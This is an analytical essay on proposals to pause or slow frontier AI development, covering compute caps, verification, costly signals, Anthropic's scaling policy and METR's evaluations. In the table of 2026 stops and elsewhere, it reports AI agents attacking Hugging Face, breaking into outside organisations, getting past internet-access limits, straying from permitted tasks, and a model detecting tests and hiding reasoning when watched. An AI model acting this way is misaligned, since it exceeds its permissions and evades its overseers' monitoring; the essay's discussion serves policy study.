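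perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

A single number such as perplexity is attractive for an agreement between rivals, provided they test on the same text and count tokens the same way. But perplexity can miss improvements from later training, which could teach a model to break into computers without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, probably for this kind of reason. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

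On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded the proposal. They wanted to limit how far AI may surpass people, with limits that could change as safeguards and human abilities improved. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can monitor a model. OpenAI's pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and common limits would restrict its rivals too. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the thresholds Amodei proposed on the same day would be compulsory.

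The AI Futures Project opposes relying on such thresholds. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a version in which a company must convince outside auditors, through a written argument called a safety case, that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Blocking deployment would also not prevent the theft of a company's research methods. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors under pressure to let companies continue might approve weak arguments, and companies would then carry on as before with official approval.

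Some of this criticism applies less to the November proposals, which would hold back training as well as deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", which largely concedes Westover's point about the state of the science, and auditors can't apply a standard that nobody knows how to meet.

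The group would rather rely on its caps on computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. They roughly estimate that capping the share used for capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI research by a year. They consider a year too short and would use it to set up something more durable. A cap slows harmless research along with dangerous research, but it takes effect before anyone has to prove where the danger begins. Thresholds seem better suited to being a final safeguard than the only way to slow development.

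### Stop early, or slow down?

Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible. Under his plan, the United States would stop first, to gain time and to show China it was serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

In terms of the two games, the United States would accept the poor payoff of waiting alone for a while to persuade China that it meant to wait. The plan could succeed if China would also prefer a joint pause but doubts American intentions. If China would race anyway, the United States would lose some of its lead.

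Scher and colleagues give a practical reason to stop early. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, a government has to control every use of it as well as any further training. Over time, chips also spread, and countries may build secret facilities. Waiting for clearer evidence of danger could therefore make a pause much harder to enforce.

Amodei would slow development without stopping it. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. This difference explains much of their disagreement over how long to hold back. Scher and colleagues are closer to Lifland, and think five years might reduce the risk substantially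 but might not be enough.

Amodei gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they can't. A pause that every country joined would remove only the first reason, so Zvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties took part. The question is useful because people who object only to losing the race should support better verification, while people who object to stopping at all may not.

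Even supporters of a joint pause disagree about stopping alone. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". By Zvi's account, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so the world also needs cautious people at the leading companies, and campaigns urging them to quit would leave less cautious staff in charge. Zvi replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that public resignations do raise the alarm. Both could be right about the effects of quitting. The choice depends on how likely a joint pause is and how much safer cautious staff make a company that carries on.

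### The case against pausing

A pause would delay benefits as well as dangers. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Rodriguez replies that people could keep using today's models, which have barely begun to change science and medicine. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* also argues that existing capabilities could support years of innovation and growth. The draft treaty would still allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Current models and specialised AI would reduce the loss, but some treatments might need a better general model and would come too late for patients who died during the pause.

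Many opponents of a pause fear that China would take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. ChinaTalk argues in response that Chinese progress depends heavily on following American companies. It puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they couldn't learn from American models, methods and stolen secrets. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy. The AI Futures Project makes the same point about models and algorithms that Chinese companies might steal.

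This is a good reply to the objection to slowing down, but a weaker reply to the objection to stopping completely. ChinaTalk considers limits on computing power and research methods, and longer holds before public release. If American laboratories stopped completely, Chinese laboratories could still learn from everything the Americans had already built. They would probably slow down only after catching up, when they no longer had anyone to follow.

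Progress might also jump when the pause ended. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before. If researchers kept improving their methods at that rate during a two-year ban on large training runs, the first run afterwards would be as effective as a run about nine times as large before the ban. New chips would add to the jump.

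The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, although Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. Leicht prefers to adjust the speed of development, slowing it when security and institutions fall behind and letting it rise when they catch up. That would avoid a sudden restart, but he concedes that nobody has settled how to do it. A treaty could similarly raise its limits in small steps instead of lifting them all at once.

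Finally, researchers may have too little useful work to do during a pause. Amodei thinks this objection was right in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from. Rodriguez gives a current example. Safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra recognized about half the time that they were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. Researchers could work on both problems without building a stronger model.

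One objection to a pause is that some of the remaining alignment problems may appear only in more capable models, which companies also hope to use to automate alignment research. Scher and colleagues answer that early models able to do this research might not solve the problems quickly, or might not be trustworthy enough to use. The objection is strongest against a pause of decades devoted only to alignment. There would be plenty to do during a shorter pause, including improving security and building the means to check compliance with a longer agreement.

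### What inspectors would have to see

Inspection would help in both games. In the assurance game, it may be enough on its own if it convinces each side that the other is probably waiting. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side must also expect a penalty for cheating. That penalty has to be above 1 if inspectors would catch every violation, and above 2 if they would catch only half.

Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers, so governments could track new chips from the factory. Finding those already in use would be harder. Scher and colleagues propose doing so by combining sales records, power consumption data, intelligence work and whistleblower reports. They would also ban anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Voluntary declarations would not be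 enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

Counting a country's chips shows how much computing power it has, but not what it uses that power for. Inspectors inside the data centres would have to tell whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, because the technology for remote checks is immature. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in permitted training runs. To enforce the limits on research, governments would interview the scientists with the skills to do it, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people.

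Better methods would gradually weaken these checks. If the number of operations needed for a given capability kept falling to a third of the previous year's level, then in just over four years a run of 10²² operations could match a run of 10²⁴ today. Inspectors would then have to watch computers a hundred times less powerful. The treaty restricts research partly for this reason.

Agreements are easier to keep when outsiders can detect a breach. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei uses SALT, the American-Soviet agreements on missiles, as the model for his limit on recursive self-improvement. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

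Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, could examine how a company trains its models and whether staff are using a new model to build the next one, if the company gave them the access it promised. But neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to trust evaluators whom a company in the other country invited in. An international agreement would probably need inspectors whom both governments accepted, and each country would worry that the inspectors might carry secrets home.

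No inspection can stop a country that openly leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose export controls and sanctions in response, followed if necessary by other means of disrupting its AI projects.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump opposes a slowdown. In September 2026 he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that he also said "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this will very highly value racing while its rivals pause. Even so, the White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged American companies to accept outside evaluators.

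Congress may take a different view. The Frontier Act, a bill from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won the November elections and will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules even if they slow development, but he expects an override to be hard. He thinks narrower measures, such as protecting models from theft, have better prospects.

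Beijing says it wants cooperation but has not endorsed Amodei's plan. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called his September essay a "Cold War playbook" because he wanted tighter chip controls on China as well as slower AI development. The foreign ministry called for an "open, inclusive" approach and an end to "fear-mongering and confrontation", according to *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape. China has also been promoting a global organisation for AI cooperation.

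*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to slow China's progress to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat could act as the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma, but only if China could escape it by pausing. If Beijing expects the chip controls to stay whatever it does, the controls give it no reason to pause.

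## Have promises to stop or wait been kept?

An American threat to restrict China's chips can persuade China to pause only if Beijing believes that pausing would end the restrictions. A promise to pause must also be believable. Any developer can announce a delay, even if it plans to abandon it, so outsiders look for a sacrifice that an insincere developer would not want to make.

### What makes a promise believable

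Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) apply this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or financial loss if it backs down. They describe four kinds, which differ mainly in when the sender incurs the loss.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
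|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does afterwards | Building facilities for testing models |
| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continuing checks on how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though its later actions can win some of the money back | Developing models whose workings people can inspect |

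Anthropic has sent at least three of these signals. Its safety framework is a tying-hands signal, because the company would lose trust if it broke a public promise. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which is a sunk cost. Hosting outside evaluators on its premises is an installment cost, because staff must keep giving them time and information.

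Only the losses that would follow from breaking a promise affect whether a developer keeps it. Suppose a developer would gain 4 by breaking a promise to wait and lose 3 because customers and staff would trust it less. It would be 1 better off breaking the promise, even if it was sincere when it made it. If the loss rose to 5, even a developer that had never meant to wait would do so. A developer that has already spent 2 on a secure data centre would still gain 4 and lose 3 by going ahead. The spending is some evidence that it cares about security, but does not give it a reason to keep the promise.

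The gain from breaking a promise can also grow. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe a "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that looks large today looks trivial once AI has raised the stakes. If the gain in the example rose from 4 to 40, a penalty of 5 would no longer deter anyone, and an aggressive state could behave well until the gain exceeded the penalty. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which intentions change because new leaders take over or existing ones change their minds. AI companies face both problems, but they have one advantage over states because they can sign contracts that a court will enforce.

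In experiments reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2021) found that all four mechanisms could make a sender more credible when the cost was high. Reducible costs could do so even when the cost was low.

Amodei believes that safety promises help a company recruit. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. By the same logic, Anthropic should lose recruits if it drops a practice they care about. Zvi likes the arrangement but suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for the job. If so, fewer of them would leave over a broken promise than Amodei's account implies.

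### Anthropic's safety policy, 2023 to 2026

The longest-running test of a precommitment in AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In September 2023 the company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they could be, and promised not to release a model until it had the safeguards for that model's level. When it announced the policy, it said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

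Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 changed first. In October 2024 the company revised its policy so that the levels referred to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and it no longer had to define each level in advance. The policy's main version history did not mention that the promise had been removed, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page showed the change. A breach can damage a company's reputation only if people notice it, and Obsolete's article appeared seven months later, on the day Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model.

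Some of the revisions made the policy more specific. In March 2025 Anthropic set out which capabilities would require extra security, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. One was the ability to help a moderately well-resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. Another was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or to speed up AI scaling too much.

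Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the policy's central pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead committed to publishing roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on risk. Its main reason for the change was that a careful developer that stopped alone would let less careful ones lead AI development.

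Under the old rule, Anthropic would have stopped regardless of what its rivals did. Whether it holds back now depends on how far behind they are, and it may seldom be far enough ahead. Mathur reports Amodei's observation that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a lead of a few months is not significant, Anthropic has promised to hold back only in circumstances it does not expect.

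Karnofsky's comparison of early safety commitments to the rough first version of a product is the best general defence of the change. Version 3 was also partly a response to evidence. Since 2023, other leading companies had published similar policies, but the United States had passed no law to hold them to a pause. However, competition was easy to predict in 2023, and the promise to pause was largely meant to resist it. A promise that lapses when rivals keep going gives a company little protection against the temptation to keep up with them.

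No public record shows that Anthropic halted training under the 2023 pledge, or announced that it had met the conditions for a halt, before it withdrew the pledge.

### Would staff play down the danger?

A hard trigger may also bias the tests. If a finding of danger automatically stops a company's main project, the people who run the tests have a reason to conclude that the model falls just short of the threshold. A softer rule would let them report what they see. Comparing Anthropic's reports from before and after February 2026 gives a rough test of this claim.

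Under the stricter policy, in May 2025, evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons, and Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards. Staff therefore did report a danger that triggered a rule, but the rule required more protection rather than a halt, so they had fairly little to lose by being honest. Anthropic also announced that it had "ruled out" any need for the stronger ASL-4 safeguards, although it had not written the detailed warning-sign tests it had once promised for that level.

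Under the softer policy, outsiders still found Anthropic's reports too reassuring. In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support its claims (METR 2026). The staff survey behind the claims had a small sample, and its questions were not detailed enough. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

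Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. METR later compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

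According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

A company's staff could honestly disagree about whether it had crossed a threshold of this kind. METR attributed about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the earlier rate. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3 or 3, in which case the same calculation gives about 1.2 or 2.6 for AI alone. A threshold set at a doubling caused by AI would fall within that range. The two organisations also measured slightly different things, because METR compared current progress with progress in 2024 and 2025, when AI was already helping somewhat.

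The estimates also changed over time. Anthropic's published figure was at least 1.5 in September, when it released Opus 5.5, and 1.7 in its later document on Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got 1.9 from the benchmark index, partly because it could include models that the company had not released. Some of the apparent understatement may simply reflect how quickly the evidence changed.

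Removing the promise to halt does not appear to have solved the problem. Two reports under one policy and one release under another are too few to show whether a hard trigger makes it worse. It probably does, since the more serious the consequences of a finding, the stronger the temptation to avoid it. But investors, customers and lawmakers also react to alarming findings, even under the softest rules. Softening the trigger addresses only one of these pressures, whereas having someone else take the measurement addresses them all.

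Zvi had been sceptical of such reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he gives the company some credit for disclosing a good deal of alarming information in its August report that it could have kept to itself.

### Promises by the rest of the industry

Other developers wrote similar exits into their frameworks. Under its 2025 clause on risky releases by competitors, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its framework of the same year that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

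Each of these provisions is reasonable by itself, but together they let the least careful company lower the standard for the whole industry. If one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a second may relax its own rules in response, and the others can then cite both. OpenAI's duty to announce such a change slows this process a little, because the company would have to state its reason and defend it.

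The White House also collected a set of voluntary commitments from sixteen AI companies in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights from theft, where eleven companies got zero. A company may protect its weights well without disclosing how, so these scores measure how much outsiders could confirm rather than how much the companies did.

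At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. On 8 February, two days before the Paris meeting, METR listed companies that had published one. The list included eight of the sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Checking whether a company published a framework by the deadline is much easier than establishing whether it follows that framework afterwards.

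### The stops of 2026

In 2026 the two leading American developers did stop some of their work, several times.

| Stop | What led to it | What stopped | Length and exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Some training of its latest models | About two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations during tests | Training in its riskier environments | Several weeks |
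| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past limits on its internet access | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in extra safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks | The model's public release, planned for October | No date given |
| Anthropic, November | Higher standards for safety and security | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January, or longer |

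OpenAI disclosed its August interruption mid-month and described it further in *Path to Astra*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company itself announced the wider September pause. In every case, the company that stopped also decided when it could start again.

These stops show that companies racing each other will sometimes halt valuable work. They are weaker evidence that companies keep promises to halt, because several were not promises. OpenAI announced its August pause after it had already stopped, so the announcement was mostly a report. The September pause is closer to a promise, since OpenAI said in advance what would have to change before it resumed. But outsiders cannot check whether the company is "confident".

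The stops in August and September also followed incidents, when continuing would have looked reckless and staff needed time for repairs. By contrast, according to Mathur, Amodei said that Anthropic's six-week delay was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred. The company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security before it began moving the further hundred or more, and they came mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the teams that run finished models. Moving people away from work that improves a model is harder to fake than setting a date, and harder to reverse quickly.

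The delay is still narrow. Anthropic is continuing research and development on a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. At least one of these runs finished after Anthropic had paused its riskier training environments. This broke no promise, because Amodei had asked the industry to slow down and had not offered to stop, but it shows how much training a company can do while truthfully reporting a pause.

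It is uncertain how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The company warned investors in its share prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and Amodei calls six weeks substantial. But the shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The blogger points out that funds tracking the MSCI share indexes had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay. Still, investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss, so it is a weaker signal than it would have been if the shares had fallen in response.

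The first test of the promise comes in January. Amodei has kept the option of postponing the run again, so a start in either January or March would be consistent with the promise. He would clearly break it only by starting the run early, or by starting on time with the security work visibly unfinished.

### Sixty days that became a year

Flu researchers once paused a line of research for far longer than they had promised. By late 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, which catch flu in much the way people do. Critics feared that such a virus might escape from a laboratory or that someone might copy the work to make a weapon. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause on such research so that governments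 and the public could discuss it.

Sixty days was too short for governments to agree on safety rules, and the researchers did not resume when the time ran out. In effect, the fixed pause became conditional on those rules. The researchers ended it in January 2013, just over a year after it began, but only for countries that had settled the conditions for the work. Researchers with American funding still had to wait for the US government's rules.

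Several things made this pause easier to keep than one in AI. Few laboratories could do the work safely, and their heads knew each other. Most relied on public grants, so a researcher who broke the pause risked losing future funding. Scientists also gain from a discovery mainly by publishing it, and publishing would have revealed a breach. An AI company can train a model, use it internally for months and profit from it, all in secret. The flu researchers competed for credit, but they didn't answer to shareholders or risk losing a market.

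The researchers kept their promise to pause, but the year did not resolve the disagreement behind it, which would have been a larger achievement. They had decided for themselves when to stop and when conditions were good enough to resume, and many of their critics remained unconvinced. In 2014 the American government stopped funding a broader class of such experiments, and it lifted that restriction only in 2017.

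### Who could check?

In the risk warnings of its share prospectus, Anthropic said it had decided to delay pretraining "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, but the prospectus is little help in checking the delay. It gives investors no right to a delay of a certain length and does not explain how to find out when the run starts.

METR has come closest to an inspection, under two arrangements that are easy to confuse. One was a study, from 12 August to 29 October, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published the results on 5 November. The other is the embedding of evaluators, which Amodei had proposed in September as the first of his three steps. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling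 policy, stressed that the two are separate.

For the study, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with important staff. In a few cases it withheld information as too sensitive. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In response, METR could only describe its access, disclose that there were redactions and say which findings depended on the missing material. According to Infobae, METR admitted that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

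The parts that were not redacted still give readers a reason to take METR seriously. It was skeptical of staff surveys whether or not their results were reassuring. In May it had faulted Anthropic for relying on one to support a reassuring conclusion, and in November it gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees using the newest model estimated their own speed-up at around 12 times. It also warned that its index might exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

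McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check the work, but said the material was commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing the details might speed up the race the company wants to slow, but any AI company could use it to justify redacting almost anything. Zvi, who wanted fewer redactions but preferred a censored report to none, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the information. Legislators or a regulator could then read the full version under a duty of secrecy, which would give the public an outside check on the work without showing rivals how to go faster.

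The terms for the embedded evaluators are better. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the METR employees may publish assessments without the company's approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

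Only METR has access at this level so far. Anthropic has created two levels below it. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but may also publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish them.

Specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much six people can do. John Strand, who owns a security firm, called the access the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the researchers to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expected the six to spend most of their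 time keeping up with the company's documents.

Krell is right about auditing everything Anthropic does, but checking a delay is a much smaller job. To verify the six-week postponement, an evaluator needs to know when the large training run starts. To verify the 14-day wait, she needs a reliable log of which research jobs used the new model, and enough understanding of the work to judge whether the exempt jobs concerned safety. Six people could manage this if Anthropic kept the log and showed it to them. METR does not have that task in any account of the arrangement.

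The evaluators' independence has limits too. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need developers' money, but it still needs their permission for access. In *METR's Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out of an earlier trial of such assessments, METR wrote that it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure. A reader commenting on one of the report's footnotes added that companies could leave the process silently at any time, and that METR held back some unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships.

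METR's later work was less deferential. In October it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities. Two weeks later it reported that Anthropic's public account understated the acceleration. Evaluators that depend on AI companies for access can evidently still publish findings those companies dislike, at least while withdrawing access would embarrass the companies more.

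Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely would be the hardest to check. Zvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out or why he would then act on it. Embedded evaluators such as METR could help him find out by publishing evidence that the company had missed or preferred not to see. They could not make him act on it, though, because they can only report that a training run ought to stop.

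## Can a delay silence people inside a company?

When evaluators report that a training run should stop, they will often have heard it first from an employee. Whether she speaks up depends on what she could lose by it and whether anyone would act on what she said, and a delay can change both.

### How a delay could quiet staff, or help them

People can use a settled rule to end an argument. Suppose a company has a 14-day waiting period, and an engineer thinks that is too short for a new model because it has behaved strangely. Her manager can answer that the policy already covers new models, which is true but misses her point. But if colleagues start using the model on day nine, she can invoke the rule without having to argue that waiting is right, because the company has already said it would wait. A rule therefore helps staff who want to keep it against those who want to change it, whether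 to lengthen the wait or shorten it.

Secrecy during a delay can stop employees from raising concerns outside the company. The public did not know that Mythos existed for about the first two months of Anthropic's four-month hold on it. An employee who thought the hold was too short could not have said so in public without revealing the model. But a delay also gives staff time to take their concerns to someone who can act on them. Members of Anthropic's safety team, for instance, won almost a week of extra tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

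A public promise can make criticism look disloyal. Once a chief executive has told the press that the company has committed to a waiting period, an employee who says it is too short seems to be attacking the company's reputation, even if nobody consulted her before the announcement. But the promise also gives her a specific decision to challenge and wording to quote, which an unwritten habit of caution would not.

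These effects can offset each other. Suppose the engineer thinks that speaking up has a 10% chance of changing a decision, that the change would be worth 20 to her, and that the harm to her from annoying her managers would be 3. Speaking up is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so she keeps quiet. If a rule she can invoke raises her chance of success to 30%, speaking up is worth 6 − 3 = 3. But if the company's public promise also raises the harm from criticizing to 7, speaking up is worth 6 − 7 = −1, so she still keeps quiet.

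### A paper that praised a rival's delay

In October 2023, Helen Toner was a researcher at CSET and a director of OpenAI. *Decoding Intentions*, which she co-wrote, praised Anthropic for holding back Claude until another company had released something as capable. It contrasted this delay with the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off.

Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner for the paper, which he thought endangered OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote, according to a New York Times report quoted by Futurism. Toner defended the paper as academic work on how hard it is to judge the intentions of companies and countries, but told the board she wished she had phrased parts of it better.

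Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked about her account. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a similar story from The New Yorker, whose source said Altman had set directors against each other. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* notes that her version also matches earlier newspaper reports, but all of these accounts may come from the same few people.

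In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. In May 2026 she testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that the dismissal had no single cause and followed a pattern concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to CBS News. Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", The Mendocino Voice reported. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but it ruled only on Musk's claims and did not decide whether Altman had misled directors about Toner.

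The dispute is poor evidence that delays silence people, because Anthropic had delayed its model and the alleged retaliation took place at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2023), Toner also denied that the directors who dismissed Altman had wanted to slow the company's work. The episode shows that praise for a rival's caution can look like disloyalty. Altman's complaint had some merit, since an investigator might give more weight to a director's published criticism than to a junior researcher's. But the complaint would not justify lying to the other directors, if he did.

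An earlier episode is closer to the misuse of a settled rule. In winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three disputed enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. If this account is right, Altman reassured the directors by citing a safety procedure whose actual results should have worried them. But the procedure also gave Toner a specific claim to check, and a general assurance that the enhancements were safe would have been much harder to disprove.

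### Exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI also had a more direct way to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from ever criticising it or mentioning the ban. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

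Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told most former employees that it was releasing them from the promise.

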